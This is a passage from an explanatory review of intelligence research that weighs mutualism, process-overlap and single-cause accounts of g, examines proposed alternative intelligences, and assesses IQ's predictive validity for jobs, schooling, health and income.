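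But regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. Among people with equal reasoning scores on the first test, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have had a bad day on that test, so they will tend to score higher next time. If nobody's reasoning changes, and the reasoning test correlates at 0.8 with its own retest and at 0.5 with vocabulary on both occasions, an analysis that adjusts for the first reasoning score will find that vocabulary "predicts" gains in reasoning with a standardised effect of 0.21. That is about what the study of adolescents found. The study of children corrected for measurement error, but it estimated that error from the agreement between parts of a test within one sitting, which does not capture day-to-day variation in performance.

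*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) makes a similar criticism of newer work. Ren and colleagues had tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. In the type of model Ren and colleagues had used, learning ability again predicted later fluid intelligence. A real effect should change sign when the analysis is run backwards in time, but this one stayed positive. Another model showed no effects in either direction, and a fifth, which included no influence between the abilities, fitted well.

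A longer study also gives mutualism little support. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (Fiedler, Barton and Kipman, 2025) followed German children from first to fourth grade. Cognitive ability predicted later maths results, but maths had only small effects on later ability. Only 366 of the 1,726 children had complete data, so the sample may be unrepresentative. These studies don't rule out weak mutual help between abilities, but none has shown it convincingly.

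### Weaker correlations among high scorers

*Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Moritz Breit and colleagues of 4,129 Germans aged two to nearly ninety. The researchers used results from the samples that set the norms for the German Wechsler tests, and found that in every age group g was weaker among people of higher ability. Earlier studies had given inconsistent results.

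Process overlap theory directly predicts this pattern of lower correlations among high scorers. Spearman knew of the pattern and invoked a law of diminishing returns, but a single cause doesn't imply it without an extra assumption. Thomson's simple model doesn't imply it either, because processes add up in the same way at every level of ability. The finding therefore favours process overlap theory, but only moderately, because a test with too few hard items can also lower correlations among high scorers by bunching their scores near the top.

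The same study found that g weakened from early childhood to about age eight, strengthened until early adulthood and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty. In the simulation of mutualism with couplings of 0.05, g strengthened and then weakened, while in the single-cause simulation it only strengthened. Neither matches the German results. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, had compared the strength of g across ages and took its stability from about age three as evidence against mutualism. With couplings of 0.065, however, the mutualism model produces a stable g after a brief early rise. Because mutualism can produce such different patterns, observing any one of them gives it little support.

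### Training one ability

Mutualism seems to predict that training one ability will raise others, yet training usually helps only closely related abilities, and trials of working-memory training have mostly had disappointing results. These results fit a single cause well, since practice can improve a specific skill without changing g, but they don't refute mutualism. In the sixteen-ability model, permanently raising one ability by 6 points would raise each of the others by only 1 point, which a small trial would miss. Abilities in the model also settle at levels that don't depend on where they start, so a temporary boost that left the underlying resources unchanged would fade.

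### General factors in other animals

If g came only from schooling, language or familiarity with tests, laboratory mice shouldn't have it. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, review experiments in which mice performed five learning tasks. All the tasks correlated positively, and the first factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variance, compared with about 20% if the tasks were unrelated. Flaim and Blaisdell's own experiment with 22 pigeons gave a less clear result. When they left out a reaction-time task, memory, associative learning and flexibility all loaded positively on one component. When they included it, they found two components and no general one.

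Correlations between tasks are weak overall in animals. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined results from many species and put the average at 0.18, compared with 0.41 in Erceg's human data. The mouse results still suggest that some of the positive manifold does not depend on human culture. They don't favour any of the four theories, because a mouse could have a brain-wide property, overlapping processes or abilities that help one another. Genetic correlations among human abilities are ambiguous for similar reasons.

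### What a decisive test would require

Van der Maas and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. By 2017 they had added especially influential "central" abilities to the model and allowed that working memory might correlate with g at close to 1, so even finding such a variable might not refute mutualism. They now think that mutual reinforcement between abilities, overlapping processes and central abilities probably all contribute to g.

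An experiment would be more informative than another correlation. Researchers could randomly assign young children to several years of lessons that raise one ability, such as vocabulary, or to equally engaging lessons in something else, and then test many abilities every year. Random assignment would remove the problem with regression to the mean. The timing of any gains in other abilities would matter most. If those abilities improved immediately and then stopped improving, the lessons probably trained shared processes. Gains that started near zero and grew for years would be strong evidence for mutualism.

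Such a trial would have to be very large. If the lessons raised vocabulary by 0.3 standard deviations, the sixteen-ability model predicts a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in each of the other abilities. Researchers would need about 6,300 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain on a single test. Combining many tests and adjusting for earlier scores would reduce the number. A null result from a few hundred children would not rule out couplings strong enough to produce all of g.

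## Looking for abilities that the general factor misses

Some psychologists think IQ tests leave out abilities that matter just as much, such as musical talent, common sense, skill with emotions or good judgement. A proposed ability counts as separate from g only if scores on it are reliable, correlate only weakly with g, and predict something that g does not.

An unreliable test correlates weakly with every other test, whatever it measures. Measurement error limits the correlation between two tests to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a new test has a reliability of 0.45 and an IQ test has a reliability of 0.95, their correlation can't exceed √(0.45 × 0.95), or about 0.65. Even if the new test measured only g, the IQ test would leave more than half of its variance unexplained, and the new test's inventor might mistake that error for a new ability.

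A new test can also predict outcomes without measuring a new ability. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.5 with job performance and the new test at 0.3. If the new test correlates at 0.6 with IQ, it adds nothing to the prediction, because g alone would give it a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with job performance. Even if the new test does improve the prediction, the reason may only be that the IQ test measured g imperfectly, since a second IQ test would usually help a little too.

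### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The American psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in 1983 that people have several independent intelligences. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic (recognising and classifying natural things), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself).

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences, along with a test of general ability and a personality questionnaire, and published the results in 2006 as *Beyond g*. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on a single general factor, g. The loadings were lower for bodily skill, music and self-knowledge. RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, reports in *The g Factor vs. Gardner's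 Multiple Intelligences* that every domain mixed g with other abilities, and some also with personality.

RIOT IQ's *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind* quotes Gardner conceding that nearly all ability tests correlate (the positive manifold). He argues that nearly all of them depend on language and logic, so people who are good at those do well even on tests meant to measure something else. That is a reasonable worry about paper tests, but Visser used nonverbal measures for most of the domains. If the intelligences were independent, someone should also have built at least one good test by now that shows it. Bodily skill comes closest to being independent, but hardly anyone claims that g covers dexterity, and whether to call dexterity an intelligence is mostly a question of definition.

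### Practical intelligence

Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, argues that conventional tests measure analytical ability and miss creative and practical ability. Practical intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, the things people need to know at work or in daily life but are never taught.

Sternberg's most interesting evidence comes from Kenya. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) describes a test of whether 85 village children knew where herbal medicines come from, what they treat and how much to take. The scores did not correlate with scores on Raven's matrices, and children who knew more about the medicines did worse on vocabulary tests. Sternberg's explanation is that families who expect their children to farm teach them local knowledge, while other children put their effort into school.

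This is a good reason not to treat a vocabulary test as a measure of ability where schooling varies so much. It is weaker evidence for a separate practical ability, because the children may have differed in what adults had taught them. With only 85 children, a true correlation of 0.2 with Raven's could also easily come out as zero.

Sternberg's own test battery has sections for analytical, creative and practical ability. When 326 American high-school students took it, a factor analysis gave a factor for each ability, and the three factors did not correlate at all. But Sternberg says the lack of correlation came from including essays, and the multiple-choice parts correlated substantially. Each ability had only one essay, which is not much to base a factor on.

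Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g*, gave the multiple-choice version to 343 students at two universities. Practical scores correlated at 0.64 with analytical scores and at 0.59 with college admissions test scores. Among the 126 students with college grades, grades correlated at 0.19 with practical scores and at 0.32 with analytical scores. So this version fails the second condition and does badly on the third.

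These figures are also relevant to Sternberg's claim that practical tests predict everyday behaviour about as well as analytical ones, so using both could roughly double the variance explained. If each test correlates at r with the outcome and at ρ with the other test, together they explain 2r²/(1 + ρ) of the variance. This is double what one test explains only when ρ is zero, and 22% more when ρ is 0.64.

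Tests of tacit knowledge for particular jobs have a better record. They predict success among business managers, salespeople and military officers, according to *Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted*. In a book published in 2000, Sternberg and his colleagues claimed that there is also a general factor of practical intelligence, distinct from g, that predicts success at least as well as g does. Linda Gottfredson replied in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003) that the evidence "collapses" on close examination. She accused the group of reporting results selectively and ignoring contrary findings, and argued that a few poorly documented studies in five occupations could not establish a general ability, whatever their results.

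Sternberg (2003), in *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence*, defended the theory by pointing to the research programme as a whole. That programme extends beyond five occupations, but the additional studies have problems of their own. In one, conducted in Russia, practical intelligence predicted adults' mental and physical health better than analytical intelligence did. But the researchers measured practical intelligence partly by asking people how well they cope, and they asked the same people about their health, anxiety and depression. Depressed people tend to rate themselves badly on everything, which could explain some of the correlation.

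In the Rainbow Project, a study of 1,015 students at 15 American institutions, adding creative and practical tests to the SAT, a college admissions test, improved predictions of first-year grades. This is better evidence, though the combined result doesn't isolate practical ability. Colleges had also admitted most of the students partly on their SAT scores, which makes the SAT look like a weaker predictor than it is. Gottfredson seems right about the general factor. Knowing how a particular job works is useful, but it looks more like expertise than a second g.

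### Emotional intelligence

Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence in 1990 as the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. Researchers have since used the name for two different kinds of test. One is a questionnaire in which people rate how good they are with emotions, and their answers largely reflect personality. Such a questionnaire can meet all three conditions, because the answers can be reliable, nearly unrelated to g and useful for prediction. But that doesn't show that it measures an ability, since a questionnaire about being hard-working can meet them too.

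The other kind of test sets problems, such as naming the emotion in a face or choosing what would best calm an angry colleague. It is hard to decide which answers are right. The best-known test of this kind, the MSCEIT, scores answers by how closely they match those of most people or of a panel of experts, so someone would lose marks for reading emotions better than the panel.

Scores on such tests typically correlate at about 0.3 with intelligence tests. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave the MSCEIT and a set of ordinary cognitive tests to 688 students, and found that emotional intelligence fitted well as another broad ability under g, alongside verbal and spatial ability. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that it adds little to predictions of job performance on average, but helps more in jobs that involve managing emotions, such as customer service. Of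 the three proposals, emotional intelligence has the best claim to be something that ordinary batteries leave out, though it is a fairly narrow ability and not an alternative to g.

### Specialised systems in every brain

Gardner relied more on people who lost one ability to brain damage but kept others, and on people who have one brilliant skill and few others, than on test scores. Both kinds of case suggest that the brain contains specialised systems.

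The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of such systems in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module in Fodor's sense deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to most of what the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and the decoding of speech are modular. He argued that deciding what to believe is not modular, because almost any piece of knowledge might be relevant.

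Mental modules are compatible with g, although people sometimes cite them as evidence against it. Modularity is about how a single brain is organised, while g is about how differences between people correlate across abilities, so modules that work equally well in everybody don't contribute to g. Separate parts can still produce a general factor if they vary together. The heart, lungs and leg muscles have separate jobs, yet people with strong hearts tend to have good lungs and strong legs, because age, illness and exercise affect all of them. A factor analysis of fitness tests would therefore find a general factor, even though the body has no general fitness organ.

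### Savants

A savant is a person with a developmental disability, often autism, who has a skill far above their general level. In 1965 William Horwitz and colleagues described identical twins, George and Charles, who could say what day of the week a date fell on. George could do it for dates thousands of years away. Both had test scores in the range of intellectual disability and struggled with simple arithmetic. In the 1970s the psychologist Lorna Selfe studied Nadia, an autistic girl in Nottingham who drew galloping horses in convincing perspective from about age three but spoke only a few words at six.

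Estimates of how common savants are vary widely. A survey of American institutions in the 1970s found that about one in 2,000 residents with intellectual disabilities was a savant. In 1978, Bernard Rimland reported a rate of nearly 10% among 5,400 autistic children, based on questionnaires from their parents. In 2009, Patricia Howlin and colleagues reported 28.5% among 137 autistic people, but they also counted people with one unusually high subtest score. The studies used different definitions, parents are not neutral judges, and none of the samples was representative, so no single figure deserves much confidence.

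The calendar's regularity makes calendar calculation less mysterious. A year can have only 14 possible calendars, seven for ordinary years and seven for leap years. Between 1901 and 2099 they repeat every 28 years, so 14 March 2054 falls on a Saturday, like 14 March 2026. The whole cycle repeats every 400 years, so extending the range to thousands of years adds little difficulty. Someone who spends years absorbed in calendars can learn these regularities, perhaps without being able to state them.

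Drawing like Nadia's is harder to explain this way. If drawing correlated at 0.5 with g, people with an IQ of 70 would average one standard deviation below the mean in drawing, and only about one in 500,000 would reach three standard deviations above the mean. Savants are probably more common than that, which suggests that their abilities develop differently and are not just an extreme of ordinary variation. Their test scores may also underestimate their general ability, because autistic people often do much better on Raven's matrices than on the Wechsler tests, which require more language and more interaction with the examiner.

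Savants show that some impressive mental skills don't require a high level of g. But a few exceptions barely change a correlation across thousands of people, so savants don't show that these skills are independent in the general population.

### Rationality and thinking biases

Rationality is a more serious candidate, because clever people do hold foolish beliefs and make bad decisions. The best-known question used to test it comes from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The arithmetic is easy, and the hard part is noticing that the first answer needs checking. Even so, Frederick found that scores on the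 test had correlations of a little over 0.4 with conventional ability tests.

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many other classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. One was the sunk-cost effect, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Another was the conjunction effect. In the standard example, people read a description of "Linda" that makes her sound like a feminist, and they judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

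Ability did help with some tasks. Stanovich and West found that people with higher ability were more likely to avoid belief bias, which is accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Higher ability also went with avoiding a common error on the four-card selection task. In that task, people see cards showing A, D, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 can prove the rule false, but many people turn over the 4.

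Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions, has the weakest link with intelligence. It is "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*. In one large study, Stanovich's group examined 15 political issues on which students' beliefs about the facts matched their politics. Bush voters, for example, were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The match between beliefs and politics was no weaker among the more able half of the students on any of the issues. Some of that match may not be bias, since a person who thinks a war made the country safer has a reason to vote for the president who started it.

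### How tasks and instructions change the answer

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave ten ability tests and four rationality tasks to 331 adults from Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. They estimated the correlation between the factors behind the tests, which removes much of the measurement error. Rationality and g correlated at 0.54. A model that treated them as the same thing fitted clearly worse than one that kept them separate, and scores on the rationality tasks were still related to one another after the researchers removed the effect of g.

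The single tasks correlate less strongly with intelligence than the factor does, partly because their reliability is low. The last column below divides each correlation by its ceiling, using the reliability of 0.81 that Burgoyne and colleagues report for their matrices test.

| Task | Reliability | Correlation with matrices | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using base rates against a stereotype | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
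| Conjunction ("Linda") problems | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Four-card selection | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Using base rates with a test result | 0.44 | −0.32 | −0.54 |

The selection task was so hard that people solved an average of 0.74 problems out of 10, which left little variance to correlate with anything. The negative figure in the bottom row is more surprising, because it means that more able people gave answers further from the truth. In one problem from that task, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test is right 99.5% of the time. Of 10,000 people, about 100 have cancer and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 50 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so a positive result means a 67% chance of cancer. Perhaps more able people gave the test's accuracy as their answer, while others guessed somewhere in the middle. Burgoyne and colleagues left this task out of the rationality factor,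 so their 0.54 covers only the tasks that correlated with one another.

Stanovich's own Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a broader test with 20 subtests, gives a higher correlation. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.695 between it and a short test of verbal ability. If both tests had a reliability of 0.85, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to about 0.8.

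The findings on the Linda problem conflict because the studies used different designs. Burgoyne and colleagues showed each person both statements and asked which was more likely, so an able person could notice that one contains the other. Stanovich and West found no link with ability when one group judged the first statement and another group judged the second. In that design nobody sees both statements, so ability can't help people compare them. The design also gives no individual bias scores, so researchers can only check whether the gap between the groups is smaller among able people, and doing this precisely takes a very large sample. Many of these studies also used university students, whose narrow range of ability lowers correlations.

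Instructions have a similar effect. In 2010, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that more able people were better at keeping their beliefs out of a reasoning problem when told to reason strictly from the premises, but not when the instructions were looser. People taking an IQ test are always told to do their best on a problem, whereas in daily life they usually have to notice for themselves that there is one. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) therefore separates intelligence from rationality in a model of the mind, where intelligence is the capacity to override a first response and rationality also depends on the inclination to do so. This inclination has been hard to measure. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a questionnaire on thinking styles explained only 3% of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained.

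There is some evidence that rationality meets the third condition. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in 2007 that people who made poor decisions on tests reported more bad outcomes in life, even after adjusting for fluid intelligence. Their measure of fluid intelligence was imperfect, so g may still explain part of the effect. Myside bias easily meets the second condition but seems to fail the first. When Maggie Toplak and Stanovich tested students on several issues in 2003, those who were one-sided about one issue were not especially one-sided about the others, so a person's bias on one issue is a poor predictor of their bias on another.

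## Checking scores against grades, jobs, health and exceptional achievement

Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and a later outcome, such as exam results, job performance or income. To measure it, researchers test a group of people and later record how each has done. Ideally, whoever judges the outcome doesn't know the scores, because a teacher who knows that a pupil has a high IQ may mark the pupil's work more generously.

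The correlation between test scores and an outcome can be too low or too high. Measures of outcomes, like test scores, contain error, often a lot of it, and this lowers the correlation. When two supervisors rate the same employees, for example, their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 or 0.6. Range restriction, which occurs when the people studied vary less than the population does, also lowers the correlation. But growing up in a prosperous family may increase both a child's score and later income, which makes the test look more important than it is.

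### Correcting for range restriction

Suppose a company tests its applicants and hires the better-scoring half. A year later it has performance ratings for the people it hired but none for those it rejected. Among the people it hired, the standard deviation of the test scores is only 60% of what it was among all the applicants, so the correlation with performance will be too low. The usual correction is

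R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the sample, U is the standard deviation of the scores in the population divided by that in the sample, and R is the estimated correlation in the population. If r is 0.25 and the population varies 1.5 times as much as the sample:

R = (0.25 × 1.5) / √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) = 0.375 / 1.038 = 0.36

The numerator allows for the wider spread of test scores, and the denominator allows for the wider spread of performance that comes with it. The formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to performance at every level, and that the employer selected people by their scores on the test itself.

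Uncorrected figures can also distort comparisons between traits. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* notes that university students often vary less in intelligence than in personality, which makes personality look more important than it would in the whole population.

### Why the estimate for job performance fell

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring and put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. The figure came from Hunter's earlier analysis of hundreds of studies in which the US Employment Service had compared scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) with supervisors' ratings. In jobs of medium complexity, the average observed correlation was 0.28. Hunter corrected it for error in the ratings, assuming a reliability of 0.60, which gave 0.28/√0.60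 = 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction with a U of 1.5. The formula above turns 0.36 into 0.50, close to his 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accepted the correction for rating error but rejected the one for range restriction. In the GATB studies, employers had not used the test to hire anyone. Most of the people tested already had the job, and their employers had chosen them by other means, such as an interview. Selection by interview narrows the range of test scores only if interview performance correlates with them. Hiring the better half of applicants by interview cuts the variance in interview performance by 64%. If interviews correlate at 0.5 with the test, about as high as such correlations go, the variance in test scores falls by 0.5² × 64%, or 16%, and U is only 1.09. To produce a U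 of 1.5, employers would have had to hire very few applicants, using a method that correlated at 0.8 or more with the GATB.

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers in all the jobs combined, which is wider than the spread among applicants for any one job. Sackett and his colleagues dropped his range correction, added later GATB studies and European data, and arrived at an estimate of 0.31. They accept that this may be a slight underestimate.

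Critics replied that studies of applicants and of existing employees find similar correlations, so both must suffer from similar restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries* (2023) that it matters whether the employer used the test in hiring. In a 1984 review by Neal Schmitt and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.34 for existing employees, 0.30 for applicants when the employer did not use the test in hiring, and 0.26 when the employer did.

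The critics also objected that Hunter had used real standard deviations, while Sackett's group relied on theory. The complaint was fair in 2022, but the data don't support Hunter's figure either. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the original GATB reports and found less range restriction than Hunter had. After allowing for the narrower range within a single job's applicants, Sackett and colleagues get a U of about 1.16 from those results and 1.06 from the later GATB studies. A U of 1.16 would raise Hunter's 0.36 to 0.41.

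Two other objections are stronger. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that averaging over all jobs hides the effect of job complexity. Hunter's corrected figures ran from 0.38 in simple jobs to 0.57 in complex ones. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, question the use of supervisors' ratings. In older studies outside the GATB programme, ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, after correction for error in the outcome. Sackett's group responds that a hands-on test shows what people can do at their best, not what they usually do. Employers care about both, but the 0.31 estimate covers only supervisors' ratings.

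Newer data show even lower correlations. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covers 153 samples from this century, reports an average observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, also found a steep decline over time, which they attribute to education. Because employers now ask for degrees, applicants for a given job are more alike in ability than they used to be. If that is right, employers can learn less from testing today's applicants, even though ability matters as much to the work as ever.

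| Analysis | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Top fifth of scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 79% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 | 67% |
| Studies since 2000 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 62% |

The last column assumes normal curves. With no correlation, it would be 50%.

The dispute continues. Several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), and *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* calls the right size of correction "actively debated", with proposals ranging from none to more than 70%. But 0.51 is hard to defend as a figure for the applicants an employer actually sees.

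### Grades, education and income

IQ predicts school results better than it predicts any other outcome in this section. It correlates at 0.6 to 0.7 with grades in primary school, 0.5 to 0.6 in secondary school, 0.4 to 0.5 at university and 0.3 to 0.4 in postgraduate study. Much of the decline occurs because weaker students leave at each stage, which narrows the range of scores (range restriction). Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) compared the ability test scores of more than 70,000 English children at eleven with their national exam results at sixteen. The general factor of the ability tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor of the exams, at 0.77 with maths results and at a little over 0.4 with art results.

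A 2007 meta-analysis by Tarmo Strenze found that intelligence test scores correlated at 0.56 with educational attainment and about 0.2 with income. Other reviewers put the correlation with income at about 0.4. It rises until middle age, so studies of people in their twenties underestimate it. Strenze also found that parents' social position predicted success nearly as well as intelligence did, which raises the question of whether test scores only reflect family advantages.

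One way to find out is to compare people from similar families. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* does this for income at 29 in two American cohorts. In the later cohort, first surveyed in 1979, an extra standard deviation of ability went with 34% more income, or 30% after adjusting for family background. The effect of family background shrank much more, from 24% to 8%, after adjusting for ability. In the earlier cohort, tested in 1960, ability made a difference of only 8%, and this vanished after adjusting for education as well. Adjusting for education is questionable, since more education is one of the main ways ability could raise income.

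*How well can we predict educational outcomes?* found that British children with the same ability score at age eight got better exam results if their families were better off, and especially if their mothers had more education.

Researchers can't measure everything that makes families different, so comparing siblings is a better control. Brothers and sisters usually share their parents' income, education and neighbourhood. In 1995, Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship compared siblings in the 1979 cohort and found little sign that family background had inflated the estimated effects of IQ on adult outcomes. Sibling comparisons may even underestimate those effects, because error makes up a larger share of the difference between two scores than of either score alone. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and siblings' scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference between their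 scores is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

### Health and length of life

On 4 June 1947, nearly every eleven-year-old at school in Scotland took the same 45-minute intelligence test. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) followed 65,765 of them to age 79. At any given age, people who had scored one standard deviation higher were 28% less likely to die with respiratory disease, 25% less likely to die with coronary heart disease and 19% less likely to die from injury. For cancers unrelated to smoking, the difference was only 4%, so smoking probably explains part of the pattern. In a similar Scottish sample, the associations shrank by 16% to 58% after adjusting for smoking and adult social position, and by 10% to 26% after adjusting for childhood circumstances.

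Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, compared 727 people from the same survey with 1,580 of their younger siblings. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with a 24% lower risk of death overall and a 21% lower risk when siblings were compared with each other, with a plausible range of 8% to 32% for the second figure. IQ was still a weak guide to which individuals would die during the study. Those who had died by its end had averaged 95 as children and the survivors 101, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15.

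More able adolescents weigh less for their height as adults, but *The association between cognitive ability and body mass index* found that this link nearly disappeared when siblings were compared in four studies. Something shared within families must have caused most of it. Other links, such as the one with mortality, remain when siblings are compared, but genes could still explain them, because siblings differ genetically and the same variants might make one of them both healthier and better at reasoning.

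### Terman's children and the top 1%

In 1921 Terman began to follow about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had an IQ of at least 135. About two-thirds of them graduated from college, when fewer than one in ten Americans did, and many became scientists, lawyers or executives. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whose scores had been too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

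The absence of laureates in Terman's group is almost no evidence that IQ doesn't matter at the highest level, though people often cite it as such. Suppose that one American in a million of that generation won a Nobel Prize in science, and that every winner came from the top 1% in IQ. Then one in 10,000 of the top 1% won, and a group of 1,500 would contain 0.15 winners on average. The two future laureates the test missed are more informative, because they show that a strict cut-off on one test excludes people capable of outstanding work. Measurement error is part of the reason. On a test with a reliability of 0.9, a child whose long-run average is 140 has about a one in seven chance of scoring below 135. Terman's test was also largely verbal, which would not have favoured future physicists.

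The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, gives better evidence. Stanley gave the SAT to twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. Because its questions suit seventeen-year-olds, even very able children's scores spread out instead of bunching at the top. The top 1% spans a wide range of ability. It begins at an IQ of 135, and one person in 10,000 scores above 156, a gap as wide as that between 100 and 121.

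David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues traced the participants into middle age. Among those who had scored in the top 1%, the top quarter had more doctorates, patents and scientific publications than the bottom quarter. By their late thirties, 44% of a group of 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 had a doctorate. In a 2007 study of 2,409 participants, those whose mathematics scores exceeded their verbal scores tended towards patents and science, while those with higher verbal scores tended towards books.

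These results contradict the idea that scores stop mattering above some threshold. They don't show how much ability itself contributed to the difference, because high scores also brought places on special courses and attention from universities. But even among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores tended to have more patents and publications.

### Ability among top earners

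Evidence on income is less consistent. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages and test scores of 59,000 Swedish men who had been conscripts. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among doctors, judges, professors and other leading occupations were unrelated to ability.

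An average of only one standard deviation above the mean is unsurprising. If ability and income correlated at 0.4, the top 1% of earners would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in income but only 0.4 × 2.7, or 1.1, in ability. The plateau in ability is surprising, but it may be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with very similar Finnish data and found that average ability rose faster near the top. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest of the nine possible test grades. Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries.

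The Swedish result also gives the average ability of men at each income, while people usually want to know how average income changes with ability. Even if extra ability always raised expected income, inheritance or luck could fill the very highest income ranks with men of more ordinary ability.

### Why output varies so much more than test scores

IQ scores follow a normal curve by design, but achievements such as publications, patents and record sales have heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few people produce many times the typical amount. In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A heavy-tailed curve fitted performance better than a normal curve in more than 90% of the samples.

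Shockley, one of the two boys Terman missed, offered an explanation in 1957. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, make use of criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. Failure at any step means no paper, so Shockley multiplied a scientist's ability at the eight steps instead of adding it up. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every step would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers.

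If a scientist's output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Such a sum is roughly normally distributed, so output itself has a long upper tail. If there are eight factors and one standard deviation on each multiplies output by 1.3, the most productive scientist in 740 (three standard deviations above the mean) produces about 9 times the median while being only about 32% better than average on each factor. If the factors correlate at 0.3 with one another, as mental abilities tend to, that scientist produces about 50 times the median.

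IQ can't itself be one of Shockley's factors, because it makes no sense to say that one person's IQ is 50% higher than someone else's. Ability would instead have to raise quantities such as the chance of solving a problem. The model still shows why ordinary correlations can mislead when the outcome is heavy-tailed. In the example with correlated factors, an ability that correlated at 0.5 with the logarithm of output would correlate at only about 0.3 with output itself.

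### Luck, accumulated advantage and practice

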